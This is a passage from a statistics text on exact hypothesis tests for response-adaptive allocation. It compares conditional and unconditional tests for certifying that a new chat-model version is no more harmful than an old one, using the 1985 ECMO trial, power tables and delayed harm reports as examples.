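The proof also works without a harm rate, under the weaker assumption that outcomes are exchangeable and the version doesn't affect whether a user reports harm. Given $h$ harms, each set of $h$ users then has probability $1/\binom{n}{h}$ of being the harmed users. For each set, the allocation rule gives the probability of each sequence of assignments. Weighting these probabilities by $1/\binom{n}{h}$ and summing over all sets and all sequences that end in table $x$ gives $g(x)/\binom{n}{h}$ again.

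Users therefore don't have to be independent. For example, a harmful prompt might become popular just before the rollout and raise the harm rate of both versions throughout. Outcomes would then be correlated, since one harm report is evidence that the prompt is circulating, but the users would still be interchangeable and the test would still be exact.

Baas and colleagues prove that the conditional test is also exact for a closed group of users. Suppose exactly 40 of 2,000 enrolled users would report harm whichever version they got, and that users arrive in random order. Each harm report then makes the next one slightly less likely, which cannot happen under a constant harm rate or a random choice among constant rates. Baas and colleagues' proof for the unconditional test does not cover this case, because it requires outcomes that behave like a mixture of constant rates.

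### Fixing the split as well

The test so far conditions on the number of harms alone. Wei and coauthors, in their 1990 paper, proposed conditioning on the number of users each version received as well. The conditional probability is then

$$P(x \mid h, n_O) = \frac{g(x)}{\sum_{x'} g(x')}$$

where the sum covers the tables with the same number of harms and the same split. It will help to call this the *harms-and-split test* and the other the *total-harms test*. Both are exact. The proof is the same for each, with the results grouped more finely in the harms-and-split test.

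If the split of users between versions is fixed in advance, the total-harms test and the harms-and-split test are identical, and with the usual ranking both reduce to Fisher's exact test. When harm reports affect the split, the two tests can give very different p-values. With four users, the most favourable table has one harm in one user on the old version and none in three users on the new version. The total-harms test gives this table a p-value of 0.25. The harms-and-split test gives the 0.8 calculated earlier, because an early harm on the old version usually produces that split.

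The harms-and-split test gives a p-value of 0.5 for old 1/2, new 0/2 and 0.2 for old 1/3, new 0/1, so its smallest p-value goes to the table in which the new version served a single user. This p-value is small because, when the old version gets three of the four users, it is usually because the new version harmed someone early, so a harm on the old version is unexpected.

The two tests disagree more sharply in the earlier 20-user rollout (old 1/1, new 0/19), where only the first user reported harm. The harms-and-split p-value is almost exactly 1. The total-harms p-value is 0.05, because a single harm among 20 interchangeable users falls on the first user one time in twenty. A developer using the total-harms test at the 5% level would therefore certify the new version even though only one user had received the old one. Over many rollouts, this developer would still falsely certify the new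 version at most 5% of the time when the versions are equally harmful, but it is much less clear whether 0.05 fairly measures the evidence in this particular rollout.

### Six p-values for twelve newborns

Statisticians had this argument over the 1985 ECMO trial, which Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues reported in *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure*. Ware (1989) gives the details in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. The investigators had ethical concerns about randomizing infants evenly once the data strongly favoured one treatment, so they used an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. They planned for ten patients to have at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment if the survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points. They aimed to choose a treatment, which takes far less data than showing that one is better.

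The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The next eight received ECMO and survived. After the trial had reached its planned size, the doctors treated two more babies with ECMO, and both survived.

*Exact 2-Sample Permutation Tests Based on the Randomized Play-the-Winner Rule* (Wei, 1988) provided an algorithm for exact tests under this rule. The algorithm gave a p-value of 0.051 for the trial. *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials* (Begg, 1990) compared that p-value with four others, which differed widely. The table below adds the p-value from the total-harms test, which counts deaths as harms.

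| Held fixed in the comparison | Assumed method of assignment | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Coin flips | 0.001 |
| Number of deaths | Urn | 0.020 |
| Order of outcomes | Urn | 0.051 |
| Number of deaths and group sizes | Coin flips (Fisher's test) | 0.083 |
| Number of deaths and group sizes | Urn | 0.28 |
| Order of outcomes and group sizes | Urn | 0.62 |

Wei's figure comes from a randomization test, which holds each baby's outcome fixed and reruns the urn. The observed assignments have a probability of 1/26. The urn could also assign all twelve babies to ECMO, with probability 1/78, and all eleven survivors would again be in the ECMO group. The two probabilities add up to 0.051. The same calculation for only the ten planned patients gives 0.064.

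Begg's largest figure, 0.62, comes from a calculation that also fixes the order of outcomes but considers only assignments with exactly one baby on conventional treatment. Under that restriction, the baby on conventional treatment was probably the one who died, because a survivor on conventional treatment would have made the urn more likely to assign that treatment again.

The p-values of 0.020 and 0.28 come from the same table, urn and path coefficient of 0.239. The total-harms test divides 0.239 by 12, the sum of the coefficients for every table with one death. The harms-and-split test divides it by 0.867, the sum for just the two tables with one death and eleven babies on ECMO. The trial can therefore look fairly convincing or worthless, depending on what the analyst holds fixed.

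The total-harms p-value also depends on how the analyst ranks the tables. It is 0.020 if the analyst ranks them by the difference in death rates, which is undefined when one treatment has no patients. If the analyst instead ranks them by the number of ECMO survivors, as in Wei's calculation, an outcome in which all twelve babies received ECMO also counts as favourable, and the p-value rises to 0.062. A developer whose rule could leave one version with no users has to decide beforehand how to rank such a result.

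None of these calculations can make up for having only one control patient. Ware notes that this baby was the most severely ill in the study. He and his medical colleagues reviewed the trial in 1985 and concluded that the evidence didn't justify routine use of ECMO.

### Which results belong in the comparison

Begg recommended conditioning on the group sizes. According to Baas and colleagues, his argument resembled one Fisher made in 1945 against Barnard's test, that a p-value shouldn't draw on experiments much less or much more informative than the one that took place. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a rollout will have 100 users or 100,000. If it has 100, it would be odd to claim more certainty because the rollout might have been larger. By the same reasoning, a developer whose rollout put 990 users on one version and 10 on the other shouldn't judge its result against rollouts that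 split the users evenly.

Thomas Fleming, a discussant of Begg's paper, replied that conditioning on the group sizes might discard information about the treatment effect, and he suggested using only the total. Fixing the result of the coin toss loses no information about which version is safer, because the toss doesn't depend on the harms. Under a harm-avoiding rule, the split does. A version that receives 990 of 1,000 users probably got them because it caused fewer harms, and the harms-and-split test ignores that evidence.

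The split determines how precisely the rollout can compare the versions, and it is partly a result of the rollout.

The ECMO study that followed in Boston shows how much information conditioning can discard. As Ware describes it, the investigators randomized babies in blocks of four until one treatment had four deaths, then gave every later baby the other treatment. On conventional treatment, 6 of 10 babies survived, compared with 28 of 29 on ECMO. Fisher's test, which does not account for the design, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.011.

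Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, found that when the design is taken into account, fixing the group sizes and the number of survivors leaves only one possible table. A split this lopsided can occur only if conventional treatment reached four deaths first, and with five deaths in all, the fifth must have been on ECMO. The harms-and-split p-value is therefore 1, and it would be 1 for any result of this shape, however much better ECMO was. In an exact unconditional analysis, Lin and Wei found a difference that was barely significant at the 5% level.

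Lin and Wei point out that a Bayesian, or anyone else who accepts the likelihood principle, would ignore the assignment rule in the analysis. The path coefficient doesn't contain the harm rates, so it cancels in any comparison of how well two pairs of rates explain the same table. If every survival rate is equally plausible at the start, the 1985 data give a 98.9% probability that survival is higher with ECMO, whether or not the analysis accounts for the urn. This approach is coherent, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often a developer who acts on such probabilities will certify a version that is no safer.

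For a developer who wants that promise, either conditional test will do, and Begg's objection becomes a reason to design the rollout better. An opening equal-split phase guarantees some data on both versions, so the total-harms test can no longer compare a reasonable rollout with one that had a single user on the old version. Tang and colleagues show that the phase is easy to include in the calculation. After $b$ users on each version, the path coefficient is simply

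$$g = \binom{b}{h_O}\binom{b}{h_N}$$

whatever method divided the users evenly, and the recursion continues from there. Lin and Wei report that the first ECMO investigators reached a similar conclusion in retrospect, saying it might have been better to start the urn with three balls for each treatment.

When there are few harms, changing a single outcome can shift the p-value substantially, whichever test is chosen. In the randomized part of the Boston trial, all 9 ECMO babies survived, compared with 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. Begg's *Comment* (1989) gave a two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.09 for these results. With one more survivor on conventional treatment, it rose to 0.21, and with one death on ECMO instead, it rose to 0.31. A developer can run the same check by changing one harm report, though under an adaptive rule a different report would also have changed the later traffic.

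### The cost of fixing the split

Another disadvantage of the harms-and-split test is that it leaves very few tables to compare. With 240 users and five harms, there are 1,416 possible tables. Fixing the split as well leaves only six if each version has at least five users, so the test is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's.

Baas and colleagues measured the effect under the randomized dynamic programming rule. They used two-sided tests at the 5% level, with a version of the Wald statistic that adds one success and one failure to each group. The table shows how often each test rejected when the treatments were equally harmful.

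| Common harm rate | Total harms, 60 participants | Total harms, 960 participants | Harms and split, 60 participants | Harms and split, 960 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.67% | 4.97% | 0.08% | 1.52% |
| 10% | 4.78% | 4.98% | 1.21% | 2.97% |
| 50% | 4.75% | 4.99% | 1.88% | 3.64% |

In the larger trial, the total-harms test's error rate reaches almost the full 5% permitted. The harms-and-split test's error rate stayed further below that limit, peaking at 1.88% with 60 participants, 2.84% with 240 and 3.64% with 960. It was lowest where harms were rare, as they are in most rollouts. Being this conservative makes the test less powerful. With 960 participants and harm rates of 5% and 2%, it detected the difference 30% of the time, compared with 48% for the total-harms test.

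In the same calculations, the total-harms test found a difference between the treatments in 4.97% of trials with 240 participants, even when neither treatment ever caused harm. The adjusted statistic adds one imaginary harm to each group, so the larger group appears to have a lower harm rate, and the test rejects when chance has made the group sizes unusually unequal. The error rate is within the limit, but no developer could defend a safety certificate based on zero harm reports and a chance imbalance in traffic. The harms-and-split test never rejected in this case.

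The developer can also keep the total-harms test from rejecting without a harm report by ranking results on the plain difference in observed harm rates, because every harm-free table then ties at zero.

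## Exact tests that cover every harm rate, and how the tests compare

The total-harms test has a separate critical value for each possible number of harms. An unconditional exact test has a single critical value, which the developer sets to keep the probability of rejecting at or below the significance level for every harm rate the two versions could share. This is Barnard's approach with path coefficients added. The total-harms test is often more powerful under adaptive rules, while the unconditional test is often more powerful under a fixed even split.

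### One critical value

As before, the developer chooses a statistic $T$ that is larger for tables more favourable to the new version. The critical value is

$$c = \min\Bigl\{c : \max_{0\le\theta\le1}\ \sum_{x:\,T(x)\ge c} g(x)\,\theta^{h(x)}(1-\theta)^{n-h(x)} \le \alpha\Bigr\}$$

The sum is the probability of rejecting when both versions have harm rate $\theta$. To get a p-value, the developer sets $c$ to the observed value of $T$ and takes the largest value of the sum across all $\theta$.

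In the four-user rollout, the most favourable table is old 1/1, new 0/3. Its path coefficient is 1 and no other possible table has as large a difference in observed rates, so the sum is $\theta(1-\theta)^3$. This peaks at 0.105, when the common harm rate is 25%. The total-harms test gave this table a p-value of 0.25 because it compares it only with rollouts that have exactly one harm. At a common rate of 25%, only 42% of rollouts are of this kind, and the table cannot occur in the rest.

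In the 20-user rollout where only the first user reported harm, the p-value is 0.05 with the total-harms test and 0.019 with the unconditional test. For the twelve newborns in the ECMO trial, with the same urn and the same ranking by death rates, it is 0.020 with the total-harms test and about 0.009 with the unconditional test. Both comparisons have only one control subject, so the unconditional test needs an equal-split phase as much as the total-harms test does.

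### Making the maximum a guarantee

The harm rate can take infinitely many values, and a computer can check only some of them. If it checks the four-user example at every multiple of 10%, it finds 0.1024 at a harm rate of 20% and 0.1029 at 30%, and misses the peak of 0.1055 between them. If a test only just meets its limit at the rates checked, missing a peak like this would break the guarantee.

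In *Exact Statistical Analysis*, Baas and colleagues solve this by bounding how fast the rejection probability can rise between grid points. For critical value $c$, its slope is

$$r_c'(\theta) = \sum_{x:\,T(x)\ge c} g(x)\,\bigl(h(x)-n\theta\bigr)\,\theta^{h(x)-1}(1-\theta)^{n-h(x)-1}$$

For any interval from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the algorithm finds the largest value that each term reaches, replaces negative values with zero and adds them up. Finding these values is easy, because a term can be largest only at an end of the interval or at a root of a quadratic equation. The total, $K$, is at least as large as the true slope anywhere in the interval, so

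$$r_c(\theta) \le r_c(\theta_1) + K(\theta-\theta_1)$$

In the four-user example, the slope between 20% and 30% is at most 0.128, so the rejection probability there cannot exceed $0.1024 + 0.128 \times 0.1 = 0.1152$. A finer grid brings this bound closer to the true peak.

The full algorithm starts with a small tolerance $\epsilon$. It spaces the grid so that the rejection probability can rise by at most $\epsilon$ between neighbouring points, which puts more points where the slope is steep. It then raises the critical value until the rejection probability is at most $\alpha-\epsilon$ at every grid point, so that it is at most $\alpha$ everywhere. The resulting critical value may be slightly higher than necessary.

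Baas and colleagues used this algorithm for trials of 60 and 240 participants. At 960 it took too much computation, so they checked only the 101 common rates from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. That probably changed their results little, since the test they studied rarely rejected when harms were rare. For a rollout, though, the rates between 0% and 1% may be the only realistic ones. With 960 users, the chance of exactly one harm report is 37% at a common harm rate of 0.1%, 0.06% at 1%, and zero at 0%. A test that wrongly certified the new version whenever there was exactly one harm report could pass the check at 0% and 1% and still be wrong more than a third of the time at 0.1%. A developer who expects rare harms needs either the slope bound or a much finer grid near zero.

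### Calibrating at one assumed rate

A common shortcut is to pick one plausible rate, simulate many trials in which both treatments have that rate, and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed. The designers of ARREST, a trial of treatments for cardiac arrest, set their threshold this way. A developer could do the same with the old version's historical harm rate.

With 10,000 simulated rollouts, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The path coefficients remove this simulation noise, but they don't help if the true harm rate differs from the assumed one.

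Tang and colleagues calculated how much this matters under Thompson sampling. Their statistic was the probability that one treatment is better than the other, assuming at the start that every rate is equally plausible. They calibrated the threshold at a rate of 50% for both treatments. In trials with 60 participants and no equal-split phase, the type I error rate reached 14.53%. The highest error rates occurred at success rates above 90%, which correspond to harm rates below 10%.

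When harms are common, the traffic split stays fairly balanced because a harm report soon sends traffic back to the other version. When harms are rare, the version that gets ahead keeps adding harm-free exposures and stays ahead. The other version may then have almost no data, so the statistic depends mostly on the starting assumption about its harm rate. Suppose the new version has served everyone, with a harm rate of 2%, and the old version has served nobody. If every harm rate is assumed to be equally plausible for the old version, the statistic gives a 98% probability that the new version is safer, because 98% of the possible rates are above 2%. If the new version's harm rate were 0.1%, that probability would be 99.9%.

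An equal-split phase only partly fixes the problem. Tang and colleagues found that in trials with at least 60 participants, the calibrated test's error rate stayed at or below 6% if the phase took up at least 60% of the trial. With 240 participants, the error rate exceeded 5% at some common rates even when the split stayed equal throughout. The 6% limit also failed to hold when they started from a prior that put most of its weight on rates close to 0% and 100%.

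The developer can also take the maximum over a limited range of harm rates, such as those up to 5%, instead of over all rates. This usually lowers the critical value, but the guarantee then holds only if the common harm rate is in that range, so the certificate should state the range.

### Conditional p-values as the ranking

An unconditional test has to rank tables with different numbers of harms against each other, and the difference in observed rates does not always rank them well. Boschloo's test for fixed groups ranks them by Fisher's p-value. In *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, Baas and colleagues generalize this test to adaptive designs by ranking tables by their total-harms p-value. The test rejects if this p-value is below the highest threshold that keeps the type I error rate within $\alpha$ for every common harm rate.

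The threshold is never below $\alpha$, because rejecting whenever the total-harms p-value is at most $\alpha$ is the total-harms test, which already satisfies the limit. The generalized Boschloo test therefore rejects whenever the total-harms test does, and sometimes when it doesn't, so it is always at least as powerful.

The four-user rollout is too small for a test at the 5% level, but a level of 25% shows how this works. These are the tables with the three smallest total-harms p-values:

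| Old version | New version | $g$ | Total-harms p-value | Largest error rate if the test rejects for this table and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 1/1 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 0.292 | 0.188 |
| 2/2 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 0.251 |

The total-harms test rejects only for the top table, and its true error rate is at most 10.5%. The generalized Boschloo test also rejects for the second table, because the error rate stays below the 25% limit. Adding the third table would raise the error rate just above that limit.

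Baas and colleagues prove this advantage for two-sided tests if the allocation rule is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the names of the two treatments leaves every path coefficient unchanged. A rollout that starts with 1% of users on the new version is not symmetric. Their proof needs symmetry because the two-sided conditional test allows 2.5% for each direction, while the p-value in the ranking combines both directions. A one-sided p-value involves only one direction, so the argument above works for any allocation rule.

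The gain from Boschloo's method depends on how much of the permitted error rate the total-harms test leaves unused. Under randomized dynamic programming, that test's error rate already comes close to 5% at some values of the common harm rate, so Boschloo's method could recover very little.

### When the new version is worse

The maximum so far covers only equal harm rates, which are the whole null hypothesis when Baas and colleagues test whether two treatments differ. For a safety claim, a valid critical value must satisfy

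$$\max_{\theta_N \ge \theta_O} P_{\theta_O,\theta_N}\bigl(T \ge c\bigr) \le \alpha$$

With a fixed split and a ranking that meets Barnard's common-sense condition, equality is always the worst case. Under an adaptive rule it may not be, but checking equality is still enough if either of these conditions holds:

- With the new version's harm rate held fixed, raising the old version's rate never makes certification less likely.
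- With the old version's harm rate held fixed, raising the new version's rate never makes certification more likely.

The first condition is sufficient because, for any pair of rates in which the new version is worse, raising the old version's rate until the two are equal can only make certification more likely. The original pair was therefore not the worst case. If the second condition holds, lowering the new version's rate gives the same result.

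The generalized Boschloo test in the example above meets the first condition. It certifies the new version with probability

$$\theta_O(1-\theta_N)^3 + 1.75\,\theta_O\,\theta_N(1-\theta_N)^2$$

which is proportional to $\theta_O$.

But a reasonable test can violate it. Suppose the developer certifies the new version only if each version has had two users and the new one has no harms. The only possible table that meets these requirements and has harm on the old version is old 1/2, new 0/2, which has probability $0.75\,\theta_O(1-\theta_O)(1-\theta_N)^2$. This probability is zero if the old version harms everyone, because the old version then gets no more traffic after its first user. The second condition still holds here, but it can fail for other tables. The table old 2/2, new 1/2 has probability $1.25\,\theta_O^2\,\theta_N(1-\theta_N)$, which is higher when the new version's harm rate is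 50% than when it is 10%. This is because a harm on the new version sends more users to the old one, and any harms there count in the new version's favour.

A table with a higher observed harm rate on the old version is most likely, within the null hypothesis, when both true rates equal the pooled rate $h/n$. The data suggest that the old version is worse, but the null hypothesis rules this out, so the best fit within it sets the rates equal. This doesn't show where a whole test's error rate is highest, because tables with different numbers of harms are most likely at different rates, and the error rate is the sum of all their probabilities.

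The harms-and-split test is an exception that needs no further check. Let $\psi$ be the odds of harm on the new version divided by the odds on the old one. Given the number of harms and the split, the probability of a table is

$$P(x \mid h, n_O) = \frac{g(x)\,\psi^{h_N}}{\sum_{x'} g(x')\,\psi^{h'_N}}$$

where $h_N$ is the number of harms on the new version and the sum covers the tables with the same number of harms and the same split. If the new version is worse, $\psi$ is above 1, which gives more weight to tables with more harms on the new version. The tables for which the test rejects have the fewest such harms, so their combined probability is highest at $\psi=1$. The harms-and-split test therefore limits false certifications for every pair of rates in the null hypothesis, whatever the allocation rule. This is a real advantage for a test that otherwise has little power.

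For the total-harms, unconditional and Boschloo tests, the developer has to check one of the two conditions or calculate the error rate over the whole region. A grid of whole percentages has 5,151 pairs of harm rates in which the new version is no safer. With 960 users, the calculation for each pair is a weighted sum over up to 148 million tables, which is a lot of computing but not impossible.

Turning such a grid into a guarantee again requires a bound on the slope, now in two directions. A simple bound always holds. Raising one version's harm rate by $\epsilon$ changes each of its users' outcomes with probability $\epsilon$, so with $n$ users it changes the probability of certification by at most $n\epsilon$. With 960 users and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, this would require steps of about one in a million, far too fine for a two-dimensional grid. Local bounds like the one Baas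 and colleagues use for equal rates would allow much larger steps.

### Allowing a margin

Sometimes the developer wants to claim only that the new version is not much worse, perhaps because it is more capable or cheaper to run. This is a *non-inferiority* claim. For a margin of $\delta$, the null hypothesis becomes

$$H_0: \theta_N \ge \theta_O + \delta$$

Baas and colleagues leave non-inferiority tests to future work, but their path coefficients work for these tests unchanged. The developer takes the maximum over pairs of harm rates in which the new version's rate is at least $\delta$ higher, and again has to check the whole region, not only its edge. The guarantee requires users' outcomes to be independent with constant harm rates. The weaker assumption of exchangeable outcomes is enough only when the null hypothesis is that the version makes no difference.

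A margin is harder to handle with the conditional tests. The total-harms test, which fixes only the number of harms, no longer works. It relies on the common harm rate cancelling, but at the edge of the new null hypothesis the two versions have different rates, and these unknown rates affect how likely each split is. The harms-and-split test still works if the developer states the margin as an odds ratio, for example that the new version's odds of harm are less than 1.2 times the old version's. The formula above with $\psi=1.2$ then gives an exact p-value.

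The scale of the margin matters when harms are rare. If the old version harms 0.1% of users, a margin of one percentage point would allow a new version that harms almost eleven times as many.

### Which test has more power

Baas and colleagues compared the tests under the randomized dynamic programming rule, with a failure rate of 5% for one treatment and 1% for the other. The table shows how often each test found a difference, with failures counted as harms. The tests are two-sided at the 5% level, and the total-harms and unconditional tests both use the adjusted Wald statistic.

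| Participants | Total-harms, adaptive | Unconditional, adaptive | Total-harms, even split | Unconditional, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 240 | 34.5% | 8.8% | 27.8% | 29.5% |
| 960 | 77.2% | 56.2% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

With an even split, the unconditional test is slightly more powerful at every size, as statisticians have long expected. Under the adaptive rule, the total-harms test is much more powerful overall, and where another exact test had more power, the difference in the tables was never much more than one percentage point.

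The unconditional test does worse because its critical value has to work for the worst common harm rate, which makes the test stricter than necessary at every other rate. With 960 participants, its type I error rate came closest to 5% at a common harm rate of 90%, which no released chat model would have. At a common harm rate of 5%, its type I error rate was only 2.3%, compared with almost 5% for the total-harms test. The total-harms test can use a lower critical value for rollouts with few harms without changing the one for rollouts with many.

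The choice of test statistic accounts for much of the gap. Fisher's test with the lowered threshold that Baas and colleagues calculated is also unconditional, and with 960 participants it detected the same difference 78.2% of the time, slightly more often than the total-harms test. A developer who prefers an unconditional test should therefore compare several test statistics before the rollout.

How much power the unconditional test loses also depends on the allocation rule. In the 1993 surgery trial that used a modified play-the-winner rule, the unconditional critical value for the Wald statistic was 1.963, almost the same as the textbook 1.96, so the test lost hardly any power. At the success rates observed in the trial, the total-harms test would have had 43.5% power and the unconditional test 43.0%.

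The adaptive rule also reduced harm. With 960 participants and harm rates of 5% and 1%, it gave the safer treatment to about 86% of them on average, resulting in about 15 harms in total, compared with 29 under an even split. But the chance of showing which treatment was safer fell from about 97% to 77%. A developer who needs the certificate may decide that this drop is too large, especially if a later release depends on the certificate.

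### Choosing the rule to suit the test

The allocation rule can be designed to control the error rate. Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, developed a method that searches for the assignment probabilities that best serve one goal, in their case better outcomes for participants, while keeping other quantities within limits.

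In *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, Baas and colleagues adapted the method to maximise average power. They required the Wald test's type I error rate to be at most 4.5% on average, and at most 5% at each of 21 common rates. One version of the rule also had to give at least half of the participants the better treatment, on average, in each of several ranges of rates. After six participants on each treatment, every assignment probability was 5%, 50% or 95%.

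With 50 participants, the unconditional test had the highest power of the exact tests in nearly every scenario under these rules. The opposite was true for randomized dynamic programming. The difference seems to arise because the constraints keep the Wald test's error rate close to 5% over much of the range and never far above it, so the unconditional critical value needs little correction. Under Neyman allocation, where the error rate has sharp peaks, the unconditional test had lower power than under an even split almost everywhere.

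When harm rates were 30% and 10%, the rule with the participant constraint had 43.8% power, compared with 39.1% for the best exact test under an even split. With 250 participants, the constrained rule raised power only slightly and sometimes lowered it. At harm rates of 10% and 5%, power was 31.8% with the constrained rule and 31.0% with an even split, and the best test under the constrained rule was now the generalized Boschloo test.

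### How long the even split should last

Tang and colleagues calculated the power of the exact tests under Thompson sampling for every possible length of the equal-split phase. With 60 participants, the total-harms test had higher average power if the phase took up less than half of the trial, and the unconditional test had higher average power if it was longer. With 240 participants and a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points, the total-harms test had higher average power until the phase took up about two-thirds of the trial. If the equal-split phase lasts the whole trial, the total-harms test becomes Fisher's test and the unconditional test becomes Barnard's.

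A longer equal-split phase did not always increase power. With 240 participants, the total-harms test's average power peaked when the phase assigned about 100 to each treatment, so letting the last 40 assignments adapt did not reduce it. Power also rises and falls unevenly as the phase gets longer, because changing its length changes every critical value. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the power for several lengths. In one example, they wanted at least 80% power for any pair of success rates 20 percentage points apart. With 240 participants, this required an equal-split phase of 63 per treatment for the total-harms test and 68 for the unconditional test.

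Most response-adaptive trials already have such a phase. Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR*, cite a review that found one in 88% of them. They propose a formula for its length based on the size of the trial, the expected difference relative to the variability of outcomes, and how quickly and accurately the rule approaches its target split. The part that depends on trial size is

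$$\frac{1000\,n}{n+1000}$$

which they treat as the number of participants available for the phase. It is 500 for a trial of 1,000, but it never exceeds 1,000, however large the trial. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 users would produce about one harm report, which tells the developer almost nothing about either version. The constant of 1,000 may suit clinical trials, but a rollout would need a much larger one.

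### Using the traffic split as evidence

An *allocation probability test* treats an allocation rule's tendency to keep sending most of the traffic to the new version as evidence about the harms. The original form counts the updates at which the rule gave the new version more than half of the traffic. Zetterstrom, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests*, compared it with other forms, including one that gives later updates more weight and one that uses only the allocation probability calculated after the last result. Under Thompson sampling, this last probability equals the posterior probability that the new version is safer.

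Using only the last probability worked best. In simulations based on a surgery trial with 121 patients, bleeding stopped within ten minutes for 90% of patients on one treatment and 70% on the other. Under Thompson sampling, the original count had 22.0% power and the last probability had 67.4%. A version of the rule that adapted slowly at first raised these figures to 26.6% and 82.5%. Fisher's test with an even split had 88.5%. The count performs poorly because it ignores how strongly the rule favoured a treatment and gives the earliest updates, which are based on the least data, as much weight as the last.

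Zetterstrom and colleagues find the critical value by simulating trials in which both treatments are equally good, but this requires an assumed rate. For success-or-failure outcomes, they show that a wrong assumption can make the type I error rate too high or too low. They suggest using the pooled rate in the observed data, which should make the assumption more accurate. The pooled rate is still only an estimate, so the test is not exact.

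The developer can avoid this problem by using the path coefficients. Under Thompson sampling, the last probability depends only on the final table, so it can serve as the statistic $T$ in a total-harms or unconditional test, as the posterior probability did for Tang and colleagues. The original count depends on the whole sequence of updates, but the developer can add a running count to the state and use the same recursion. With either statistic, the test is exact when the harm rates are equal, but a safety claim still requires the check for a new version that is worse.

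## Traffic decisions made on late harm reports

The path coefficients so far assume that every earlier outcome is available when the allocation rule assigns the next user or block. In real rollouts, harm reports often arrive later. Suppose a chat model serves 10,000 users a day, half of them on the new version, and every harm report arrives three days after the exposure. The new version will have served 15,000 users before the first report can change the split. If its harm rate is 6% and the old version's is 5%, those users will experience about 150 additional harms. Every later split will also use data that are three days old.

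Suppose also that the developer runs the test only after the last reports arrive, so that the final table is complete. (Reports still missing at the analysis cause a different problem.) The delay then doesn't change the outcome factors in a table's probability, but it does change $g$, because the rule would have assigned some users differently if the reports had arrived sooner.

### Keeping track of pending users

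In *Exact Statistical Analysis*, Baas and colleagues handle a delay of known, fixed length $d$. When the rule assigns a user, the outcomes of all earlier users except the last $d$ are available.

The table of known outcomes then doesn't hold enough information for the recursion. Suppose $d=1$ and the first two users, one on each version, reported no harm. The third user already has a version but no outcome yet. If that user reports harm, the table becomes either old 1/2 and new 0/1, or old 0/1 and new 1/2, depending on the user's version, which the current table doesn't record.

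Baas and colleagues therefore add the pending assignments to the state, as an ordered list. At each step, the rule uses the known outcomes to pick a version for the next user, who joins the end of the list. Then the outcome for the user at the front arrives, and that user moves into the table. The probability of this step is again a factor from the rule times a factor from the harm rates, so the recursion for $g$ still works. After the last assignment, the remaining outcomes arrive without any new users joining. The developer can then use $g$ in the conditional and unconditional tests as before.

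### Four users, with each report one assignment late

In the earlier four-user rollout, the first user gets the old version, the second gets the new one, and each later user gets the version with fewer known harm reports, with a coin flip for ties. If each report arrives one assignment late, the third user's version depends only on the first user's outcome, and the fourth user's version depends on the first two. With one harm in total:

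- If the first user reports it, the rule gives both later users the new version. This adds 1 to old 1/1, new 0/3.
- If the second user reports it, the rule doesn't know yet when it assigns the third user, so it flips a coin. It then gives the fourth user the old version. This adds 1/2 to old 0/3, new 1/1 and 1/2 to old 0/2, new 1/2.
- If the third or fourth user reports it, the news comes too late to affect anyone. Coin flips assign both users, and the two cases together add 1/2 to each of the four tables that can result.

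| Old version | New version | $g$, instant reports | $g$, late reports | p-value, instant | p-value, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0/1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0/1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 0/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0/3 | 1/1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The p-values are for the total-harms test. When reports arrive late, a test built for instant reports can give the wrong p-value. For old 1/2, new 0/2, it gives 0.4375 instead of the correct 0.375. An overly large p-value only reduces the test's power. For old 0/1, new 1/3, its p-value is too small.

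The harms-and-split test's p-value can be off by more. When the old version has 1 harm out of 3 and the new version has 0 out of 1, the instant coefficients give a p-value of 0.2, but the correct value is 0.5. If the versions were equally harmful, a developer who used the instant coefficients and tested at the 20% level would still reject the null hypothesis in half of the rollouts that end with this split and one harm.

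The delay also makes the rule asymmetric between the two versions, because a harm to the first user can redirect two later users, while a harm to the second can redirect only one. The two-sided Boschloo test's guaranteed advantage depends on symmetry. Tossing a coin to decide which version goes first would restore that symmetry.

Longer delays change the p-value more. In the 20-user rollout where only the first user reported harm and the other 19 got the new version, the total-harms p-value was 0.05. If reports arrive five assignments late, coin flips also assign the third to sixth users, and all four must get the new version for this outcome to occur. The coefficient falls to 1/16 and the p-value to 0.003. This p-value is correct, but it is still based on a single user of the old version.

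### The cost of a longer memory

A list of $d$ pending users can take $2^d$ forms, so the delay multiplies the number of states by up to $2^d$. With 960 users, a delay of ten raises the number of states from about 148 million to as many as 152 billion. Because the number of tables grows with the cube of the number of users, each additional three users of delay roughly halves the largest rollout a given computer can handle. Baas and colleagues' program can handle about 1,000 participants with 64 GB of memory, so a delay of ten would reduce that to about 100. A chat model can have thousands of users pending at once, and no computer could store every possible list.

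Updating the split in blocks removes most of this cost. If outcomes arrive one block late, all the users in the pending block become known together, and their order doesn't matter. The state needs only the number $m$ of them who have the old version. For blocks of $b$ users, the recursion becomes

$$g_t(x_t, m') = \sum_{x_{t-1}} \binom{m}{\Delta h_O}\binom{b-m}{\Delta h_N}\; q(m' \mid x_{t-1})\; g_{t-1}(x_{t-1}, m)$$

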